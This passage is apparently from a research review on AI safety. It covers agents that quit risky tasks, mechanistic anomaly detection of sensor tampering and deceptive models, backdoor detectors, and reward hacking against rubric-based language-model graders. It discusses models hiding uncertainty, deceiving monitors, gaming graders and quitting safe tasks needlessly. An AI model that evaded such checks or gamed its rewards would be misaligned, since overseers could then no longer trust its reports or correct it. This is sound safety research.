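| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
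| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is slightly misleading. Among the six proprietary models, which gained 0.64 in safety, helpfulness fell by about 0.10, three times the average loss but still small beside the gain in safety. Among the open models, most of which rarely quit, helpfulness rose by about 0.04.

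It is also unclear how much of the gain came from quitting. GPT-5 quit in 17 of the 144 scenarios, and its total safety score rose by about 48 points. For quitting to explain the whole gain, those 17 runs would have had to improve by an average of 2.8 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompt probably also made the model more careful in the scenarios it finished, or part of the difference is noise. Plaut lists this as a limitation and plans to add a prompt that urges safety without mentioning the option to quit.

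A larger gap in the evidence is how often agents quit tasks that are safe. Every ToolEmu scenario contains a hidden risk, so quitting is often right and does little harm. Most ordinary office tasks are safe, and an agent that quits whenever it "cannot rule out negative consequences" might stop constantly. A test on several hundred harmless tasks would show whether Claude 4 Sonnet's 72 percent reflects good judgement about risk or a general readiness to stop. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

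Still, this safeguard roughly doubled the safety score for several models, and adding it to an existing agent requires only a few lines of text, not access to the agent's training data or internal representations.

### Where the distance measure comes from

The theorems assume a suitable distance measure, and the CoinRun tests show that training an agent to get rewards may not produce one. If the description of a CoinRun level includes the coin's position, a level with the coin in the middle is far from every training level, and an agent with the distance check would ask for help as soon as the level began. If the description consists of the features that the agent learned, and these leave out the coin, the level is practically identical to a training level and the agent doesn't ask.

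Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors in effect compute distances in a space where similar situations carry similar risks. In his example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the spots would have to place the two far apart, and its designer would already need to know about the jump.

Near misses raise a similar difficulty. A person would learn a lot from a car passing within inches of another, even though it does no damage. Plaut would like agents to learn from near misses too, but notes that assumptions of gradual change don't describe them well. A near miss and a crash are close together by most measures of distance, but only the crash does irreversible harm.

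The algorithm in the mentor theorem asks some questions at random and others when a situation is too far from earlier ones. In CoinRun, random questions worked about as well as those triggered by detectors, or better. A designer building such an agent today might therefore rely mostly on random questions, which need no distance measure. But random questions usually miss a rare danger. If an agent asks on 1 percent of its steps and one step in a million would break a vase, it will nearly always break the vase without asking.

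### An agent that hides its uncertainty

All of this assumes that the agent reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport it and avoid asking for help, since help would interfere with its goal. He replies that he intends the approach as part of training, which may continue after release, and not as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after release. The aim is to train an agent that is uncertain about its true objective. Such an agent has a reason to ask for help, because the answer tells it more about what it is supposed to achieve.

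The reply is reasonable for the agents in the mentor theorem, where asking is part of the algorithm and the mentor is the only source of information about what is safe. It is harder to apply to an agent like the one in CoinRun. That agent was not trying to hide anything, but its training had left it heading for the wall with about the same confidence as before. To be uncertain whether it should pursue the coin or the wall, it would have to represent them as two different things.

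## Attempts to detect unusual reasons inside a model

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin with about its usual confidence, and an agent with the wrong goal might hide its uncertainty on purpose. If developers can't rely on what an agent reports, they can still examine the computation behind its output, as mechanistic anomaly detection attempts to do.

Eric Neyman gives a simple example of the problem in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. Neyman works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed mechanistic anomaly detection.

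### The diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano made the proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In his example, a diamond lies in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. An agent could use the model to protect the diamond by searching for plans after which the model predicts that the cameras will still show it.

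Suppose one plan locks the vault, and another lets a robber take the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of each camera. The model predicts the same images for both plans, and both predictions are correct. More accurate predictions therefore wouldn't help here, although they would help with the planners that exploited a world model's errors.

The model predicts an image of a diamond for both plans, but for different reasons. It does so with the first plan because the diamond is there, as in all the examples that people have checked, and with the second because of the photograph. Christiano suggests treating the first reason as normal and testing whether it still explains the prediction for each new plan.

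Detecting an unusual reason inside a model is different from checking whether the plan looks unusual. A plan that installs a new kind of lock is unusual, but the cameras will show the diamond for the normal reason. A plan that hangs a picture of the diamond in front of a camera may consist entirely of familiar steps. Christiano notes that a model can process an ordinary input in an abnormal way and an outlier in a normal way. For example, a language model might write the same word, "screams", because it represents a character as scared or as excited.

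The detector doesn't need an explanation that people can understand. Suppose some parts of the predictor track the diamond and others track objects in front of the cameras. On the trusted examples, the first group is enough to account for the predicted image. If the image for a new plan depends heavily on the second group, the detector can flag the plan even though nobody knows what those parts represent.

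Some failures would escape such a detector even if it worked perfectly. The CoinRun agent probably ran to the wall for the same reason as in training. A coffee robot whose grader had learned to rate only the coffee would also break the vase for its normal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection addresses cases where something inside the model distinguishes the bad plan from the good ones, so it can't help when the model never learned that distinction.

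### Searching for an explanation that fails

ARC's method starts with a set of examples in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. It then looks for an explanation of the model's predictions in terms of its weights and inputs. The explanation has to cover why millions of pixels form a diamond, why the views from different angles agree, and why the diamond stays the same over time. In a model that simulated physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies.

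A real model would probably have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and a few of the trusted examples might involve tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore looks at parts of the explanation. Suppose there are *N* separate reasons, which account for shares *p*₁, …, *p_N* of the trusted examples. The designers choose a number ε that they believe is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons. A set of reasons *S* is plausibly good if

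Σ *pₖ* over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ *pₖ* over all *N* reasons.

For a new plan, the detector finds the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the prediction, and flags the plan if that set fails to account for the prediction. These made-up shares show how the choice of ε matters.

| Why the cameras show the diamond | Share of trusted examples | Flagged if ε = 0.3% | Flagged if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
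| Nobody touches it | 95% | No | No |
| A guard cleans it and puts it back | 4.8% | No | No |
| It falls off its stand and a guard puts it back | 0.15% | Yes | No |
| The cameras show an old recording | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |

With ε = 0.3%, the detector can leave out either of the two rarest reasons, so it flags both the fallen diamond and the recording. With ε = 0.1%, it makes the right decision in all four cases, but the designers have to be sure that less than 0.1% of their examples involve tampering. Christiano gives an extreme case with a billion good reasons, each with a share of one in a billion. If ε is also one in a billion, the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He suggests lowering ε, and also having the AI propose plans that work for each reason about as often as in the trusted examples. The second suggestion resembles the quantilizer's use of a base distribution.

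The method also depends on what counts as a part of the explanation. If the detector could leave out individual cases, it could always leave out the new one, so it would flag everything. ARC wants the parts to be more like the terms of a sum.

Christiano hopes that the same method could catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects supervision. Vikrant Varma, a commenter, objected that the model's deceptive reasoning would be one of the causes of its good behavior in training, so the explanation would include it. Christiano replied that the model always decided to tell the truth in training. An explanation that replaces this decision with the constant "tell the truth" accounts for the training examples equally well but doesn't account for a later lie, so the detector would flag the lie.

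### The missing definition

In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and finding one is much of the difficulty. Its researchers were working on heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do without proving it. Their estimates can change when someone points out a new consideration. Jenner and colleagues wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that there was no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. Even with a definition, someone would need an algorithm that finds explanations for a large network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible.

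Ramana Kumar, another commenter, doubted that an explanation of the model's circuits would keep corresponding to real diamonds. Circuits that track whether an object persists might work throughout training and then fail on a new input. The old explanation would still account for the prediction, but the diamond would be gone. Christiano didn't think this could happen and asked for a concrete example, including what would make the diamond appear on camera. He was less worried about the model simply making a wrong prediction, because developers could train it on the new data.

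That reply works for mistakes that people can survive and notice. It gives less protection to a planner that searches for errors, because the model may mispredict the effect of one push through the same mechanism it uses for every other push. A designer would still need the checks that the planning experiments used to test the world model's accuracy.

### Prime numbers and hidden differences

Even if two mechanisms differ, there may be no efficient way to tell which one produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. The only numbers that pass for every *a* are the primes and a few non-primes called Carmichael numbers.

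The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no smaller factors, but 561 passes by coincidence. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test would see the same result for 561 as for a prime. If they used AI to search for a number that passes and has some property rare among primes, the search might well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to images of smiling people might return one that tampers with the cameras.

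Better tests exist for primes. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, can show that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1. But there is no obvious automatic way to derive this test from the Fermat test, and mathematicians had only the weaker Fermat test for many years.

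ARC knew of no case in which two mechanisms were clearly different but could not be efficiently distinguished. The essay still gives only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Even a single strange counterexample that might otherwise interest only theorists would matter to ARC, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

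If no efficient test for tampering existed, other approaches would suffer too. People might understand every step of the model's computation and still be unable to determine which mechanism was responsible. ARC considers several fallbacks:

- Designers could add so many well-protected sensors that tampering would be harder than doing the task.
- They could make accidental tampering nearly impossible, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes plans.
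- They could try to show that a capable AI must understand the situation well enough for its knowledge of the tampering to be detectable.

The first is the most concrete, but ARC finds it frightening to rely on because the most capable AI systems would be looking for ways to tamper, and only the defenses would stop them.

### The patient who is healthy for a new reason

A good new plan may also work for a reason that never occurred in training. Suppose the diamond stayed safe in every trusted example because nobody tried to steal it. If an agent then invents a defense that stops a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and a detector might flag the defense as strongly as it would flag a fake image. Checking for unusual reasons can therefore block good new ideas, just as checking for unusual plans can.

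Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's essay, argued that this is the typical important case. If people want an AI to design a cure for a currently incurable cancer, there are no examples of the cure working for the normal reason. Vaniver thought the method might still work, because a question such as "is the patient healthy?" may have a normal reason behind its answer. Vaniver was less sure about something like a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around a star.

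Christiano agreed that people want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but don't need the patient to remain healthy for the normal reason. The camera should show a healthy patient because the patient is healthy, whatever the cause of that health. The detector therefore needs to ignore new causes of health and flag new causes of the image. Christiano sees no way to do this with only one sensor, because the normal chain of causes runs from "nobody is ill" to the image, and nothing marks the point where health comes in.

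ARC suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, their readings agree because both depend on the diamond. For a new plan, the detector searches for an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the agreement in training and for each of the two new readings separately, but not for the agreement between the new readings.

With the clever defense, any such explanation must include that the defense keeps the diamond safe, since otherwise it can't account for either new reading. It must also include that a safe diamond affects both sensors, since that is why they agreed in training. Together, these two facts account for the new agreement, so the plan passes. With tampering, an explanation can include that the robber fakes the image and that the robber fakes the weight, but omit that one robber coordinated the two. Such an explanation accounts for each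 reading but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan.

For the patient, the sensors might be a camera and a blood test. A real cure would pass, and a doctored video with a forged blood sample would not. But a drug might also pass if it removed every symptom that either sensor can detect while the cancer kept growing, because the absence of symptoms would make the two readings agree, just as it did for healthy patients. A scan that shows tumors directly would help, so the designers have to choose sensors that depend on health in different enough ways.

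Christiano was more confident in the general direction of research than in this strategy, and ARC mostly put the strategy aside until it had a working notion of explanation. He also pointed out that a detector with false alarms would still be useful where people can review the flagged cases. An AI could do things no human understands and still not be flagged, as long as the camera's image arises in the usual way.

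### Objections from a former ARC researcher

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left with serious doubts about this plan, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains some of them. One of the theorist's main worries is false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see how a definition of "the usual reason" could include this event but exclude tampering. The theorist suspects that even a robber with a slightly unusual drill would cause a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only for more outlandish events, but neither side could test its view without a working algorithm.

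A later idea at ARC relies on the fact that incomplete tampering tends to produce an inconsistent picture. If the detector deletes half the actions from an honest plan, the predicted images may show an empty vault, but all the cameras will agree. If it deletes half the actions from a plan that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty stand. The theorist considers this clever but lists several problems:

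- A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, so the detector would need an efficient way to search them.
- The AI might hire people to tamper, or build another AI to do it. Deleting part of such a plan may just make it fail, without any inconsistency between the cameras.
- An honest AI might protect every camera from a robber. Deleting half of its actions would leave half the cameras unprotected, so the detector would flag the honest plan.

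ARC hoped to solve the second problem by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. But nobody had worked out how to do this, or what would happen to the predicted images after deleting a fact such as "gravity is constant".

The theorist also questions whether a betrayal would have an unusual reason. A model that wants power may behave well in training because that helps it gain power, and later betray people for the same reason. Christiano's answer about the constant decision applies here, since the constant decision doesn't explain the betrayal. However, his answer depends on the model never having done anything subversive in training, and small acts of sabotage could have gone unnoticed.

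Another objection is that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about the world, which no analysis of the model's circuits could derive. The detector has to treat some facts like this as given. But if it also treated "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it could miss deception.

### ARC's answers and its odds

An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* agreed that false alarms were among the biggest objections. The researcher thought the best case for the program was that a theory of explanation people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, whether or not the specific plan for anomaly detection worked.

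In a longer reply in 2026, someone who had returned to ARC gave a more definite answer about basic facts. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept basic facts only about the data. In 2025 it might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a basic fact about a chess program. It now wants to calculate from the program's workings how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, and to get a more accurate answer than a set of test games would give. Facts about the data should also be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not count as basic.

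This makes the program more ambitious but easier to test. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation, also with roughly a trillion parameters, that would help answer many different questions about the network. The reply also concedes that if an aligned AI builds a second AI, the second one is not guaranteed to be aligned.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates the odds of the program's two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so training methods that produce complex networks could also produce explanations of them. The director puts this at less than 50-50. Overall, the director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before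 broadly superhuman AI makes ARC researchers' work obsolete. If the program fails, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

These estimates may be optimistic, since they come from someone who chose to lead the program, but they are hardly promotional. According to the essay, ARC has recently spent little time on how to define goals by what causes the sensor readings, because finding explanations is probably the main bottleneck. The two-sensor idea for new plans therefore seems to have advanced little since 2022.

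### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

While ARC works on a definition, other researchers have tested simpler detectors on models trained to answer questions in two different ways. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published experiments on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer accurately when the prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking for wrong answers does not reliably detect when a model is following it.

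The detector's training examples were all easy questions for Alice. The test used hard questions for both characters, and the detector had to pick out Bob's. This imitates the situation where people can check a model's work only on simple tasks and want to know whether the model still works the same way on tasks they can't check. The average AUROC was 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the difference between the characters well.

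These results probably overstated how well the detectors worked. The word "Alice" appeared in every training example and in none of Bob's prompts, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the name. EleutherAI then made a harder version with 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for those who answer like Bob. The detector's training examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used other names of both kinds.

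*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the fullest results on this version, from tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors had only the trusted examples, as they would when trying to catch bad behavior the first time it occurs. The best of these had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors also had the unlabelled test examples, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. This easier setting suits developers who can let some bad behavior through and learn from it.

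The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the characters differently on the population task, but even the best detector reached only 0.58 there. On some other tasks, poor detection may mean little because the model never learned the difference. A set of science questions was also flawed because over 99 percent of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99 percent of the hard ones had the answer "false".

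Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be effective in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes use would probably require advances in both detection and evaluation. This seems right, if anything too optimistic for a planning agent. A developer who had tested a detector only on arithmetic would have expected it to work almost perfectly, but on city populations it would have done only about as well as chance.

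A more encouraging result is that a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral when Alice and Bob would give the same answer, compared with 0.79 when they would disagree. When they agree, checking the answer alone could not tell them apart. But the prompts still contained different kinds of names, so the detector may have detected the model's representation of the character rather than its use of the faulty rule.

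Most of these detectors measure how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on trusted examples, so they also check for familiarity rather than test explanations. A second group comes closer to ARC's idea by estimating how much each part of the network affects the answer. These detectors were worse overall, but in a number of cases they did modestly better than chance where the first group did not. Simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

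### Backdoors and a test from 2026

Christiano also recommended testing detectors on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a small patch in an image, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily measure whether a detector works. The designers of the detector have to commit to a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor, which makes the test hard.

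*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector based on a question close to ARC's. The detector measures how far examples from a trusted set can account for the model's output, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of an anomaly. On BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks on image models, it had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating isn't comparable with the quirky-model results because it is not an AUROC. The detector also improved significantly on earlier methods for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that look at internal activity.

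This is real progress on a task with a clear right answer, but it is much weaker evidence about plans, because an attacker has to train a backdoor into the model with examples of the bad behavior. Jenner and colleagues point out that a scheming model might first show such behavior after release, with no similar examples in its training. They also warn that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this is so. None of the backdoor or quirky-model tests includes a good new solution that the detector should let through, so they don't address the problem of the patient.

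## Evidence from language-model graders and deployed agents

Researchers planted the failures in the backdoor and quirky-model tests. Language models that grade other models' work provide evidence about failures that nobody planted, because developers now use those grades as training rewards.

### Written rubrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, but most plans can't be checked this way. For example, when a language model advises someone on what to do about a child's fever, its answer is a plan whose quality depends on several things at once. To grade the answer, developers can write a rubric for the question and have a second language model mark whether each criterion is met.

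Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

*R* = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight.

Suppose the fever rubric gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for the right dose of medicine, 2 for a warning against aspirin and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose gets 9/12, or 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable answer as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can also penalize faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes.

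During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. Repeating this thousands of times amounts to a search for answers that the grader rates highly, even if the finished model writes only one answer.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grade as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The bias and noise together make up the grader's error from the earlier argument. Noise varies between gradings, so much of it should average out over a long training run, but a bias, such as higher grades for longer answers, rewards the same habit every time.

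### Rising scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and his co-authors trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. In each field, they did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training.

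Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions per field and found the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated the weighted share of these criteria that all three reference models rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the reference models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
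| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The third column is a share of all criteria and the last is a share of new credits only, so the two are not directly comparable. The rejected share could also rise only because the model runs out of real improvements. But the weak grader's scores kept rising after the reference scores levelled off, so the model was still learning, and much of what it learned was how to get credit it didn't deserve. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

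Most of the 53,447 wrong credits came from ordinary mistakes. The grader accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but lacked the specific claim. The mix of these mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders. A familiarity check, which looks for unusual answers, might flag few of these errors, because an answer that gives only one of two required warnings isn't unusual.

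Quality also declined with the strong grader. The reference models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent without it. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. People can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead, much as the coffee robot's developers didn't think of the vase. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this weighting as a plausible explanation, since they did not retrain with different weights to test it.

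They ran each setting only once, and their reference judges are language models that may make the same mistakes as the graders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in every repetition of its training runs. In clinical consultations, coverage rose by 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Without a rubric, judge models from two other families chose the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the training grader's own family measured a smaller loss, so developers who check their results with a similar model may underestimate it.

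Developers can watch for such a split during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades answers to out-of-distribution questions every 20 steps to measure how much the training judge overrates them. Developers of the most capable models may not have a stronger judge to use.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference scores peaked, whereas the weak graders' scores peaked only at or near the end of training. The gap is a promising signal for when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which answers are bad.

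### Graders on shifted inputs

The rubric experiments do not show whether a grader also gets worse when its inputs change for reasons other than training. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model, trained on English data, that had to pick the better of two summaries of a text. The researchers translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

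They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| The texts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| The summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
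| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Changing the summaries, which the reward model grades, did more harm than changing the texts. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence also fell, and the model was better calibrated than on normal summaries. Low confidence on garbled summaries is of limited use to a planning agent, because its worst candidate plans are probably fluent but subtly wrong.

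Their detector uses only the two grades, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*S* = −log(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ),

where a higher *S* means less familiar. This makes some sense for ordinary data, but it is almost exactly the wrong detector for an agent that searches for high grades. Two summaries with grades of 2 and 1 have an *S* of −2.3. If the first summary fools the grader into giving it a 9, *S* falls to −9.0, so the pair counts as more familiar than before. A search that raises the grade automatically gets past the detector.

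*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that models grading the steps of a mathematical solution consistently overestimated the chance of reaching the right answer. Its recalibration method largely removed this bias, but the simpler methods tested alongside it did poorly on competition problems outside their training distribution.

Training creates another kind of shift, because the model's answers change as it learns. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a grader that gives the probability that a solution is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then measured its calibration on 25,600 answers to mathematics problems from a model in training. Its calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they read the probabilities directly from the output of the same underlying language model. The model in training improved from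 72.2 to 76.8 percent on a standard test, about as much as when it learned from the answer key.

This result is encouraging, though the researchers work for the company that built the grader, and the training lasted only 100 steps. The grader also did worse when they trained the model only on problems the model had mostly failed. On average, the grader gave the model's answers to these problems a 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. A grader is most useful to a planning agent on difficult tasks, so overconfidence there could matter more than you would expect from its average error.

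### Disagreement among graders

One grader can be overconfident, so developers might train several and distrust a plan when their grades differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early test of this idea for language models. Its methods included reducing the reward when the graders disagreed and using the lowest grade any of them gave, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Ensembles often helped, but in another 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not remove errors that all the graders shared.

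More recently, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with the same base model and training data gave substantially different grades to the same answers, and the differences were not just constant offsets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, two of them ensembles, and none was best throughout. The size and prior training of the base model mattered more than the method. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how reliable the estimates are once a model has learned to get high grades.

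Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can miss the worst errors. Suppose the error of each of *J* graders is *c* + *u*, where *c* is an error that they all share and *u* is independent for each grader. If the errors average zero, then

variance of the average grade's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*,

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) · (*J* − 1)/*J*.

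The shared error doesn't appear in the second line. If five graders have a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and separate errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of their average error is about 1.01, but their disagreement is only 0.03. Five other graders with no shared error, but separate errors with a standard deviation of 2, have a disagreement of 3.2, a hundred times as large. Yet the variance of their average error is 0.8, slightly lower than in the first group.

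A better formula for disagreement wouldn't detect an error that all the graders share. If every grader gives a plan two points too many, the grades are the same as if the plan were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the grades alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so developers need an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. The coffee robot had this problem when all its networks had learned to rate only the coffee.

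Afrin and Shihab also tested five real graders on school-level mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems.

| How they chose an answer | Problems with a correct choice, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 9 |
| Average of five graders | 12 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
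| Best possible choice | 44 |

The differences among the first three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The full ensemble did slightly but measurably better than the five single graders did on average. It also overrated its chosen answers less. The penalty for disagreement, which is the closest of these rules to a familiarity check, added at most one correct answer.

Elsewhere in the same work, four graders were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If their errors kept the same average correlation, even a thousand graders would be equivalent to fewer than two. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned grader, and that grader's mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

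### A model's own confidence

Using a single model's confidence in its answer as a detector would take much less compute. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) studied this confidence in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as A, B, C or D. They found that these probabilities are well calibrated after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but that post-training, which turns it into a chat assistant, makes them miscalibrated. The probabilities still help to predict which answers are correct.

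A chat model can be overconfident and still have confidence scores that help filter out its errors. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 99 percent confidence and gets 80 right, then answers another 100 with 90 percent confidence and gets 50 right. It is overconfident both times, but a developer who accepts only the answers given with 99 percent confidence reduces the error rate from 35 to 20 percent. The developer needs some questions with known answers to find a good threshold, and the threshold may stop working on questions of a different kind.

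There are several reasons why this might not carry over to long plans:

- A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, but a plan may contain thousands of words, and its probability depends heavily on how it is worded.
- One of the listed answers is normally correct. An agent's candidate plans may all be bad, so the most probable of them can still do harm.
- Whether a plan works depends on facts that may be missing from the text, such as whether there is a vase on the counter.
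- A test taker can't pick the questions. An agent that selects plans partly for high confidence will tend to find the ones about which it is wrongly confident.

Confidence also doesn't measure familiarity. A model may be justifiably confident about the sum of two numbers it has never seen together, while a coin toss should leave it uncertain however familiar coin tosses are. In CoinRun, the agent's confidence hardly changed when the coin was moved, even though its goal no longer matched the intended one.

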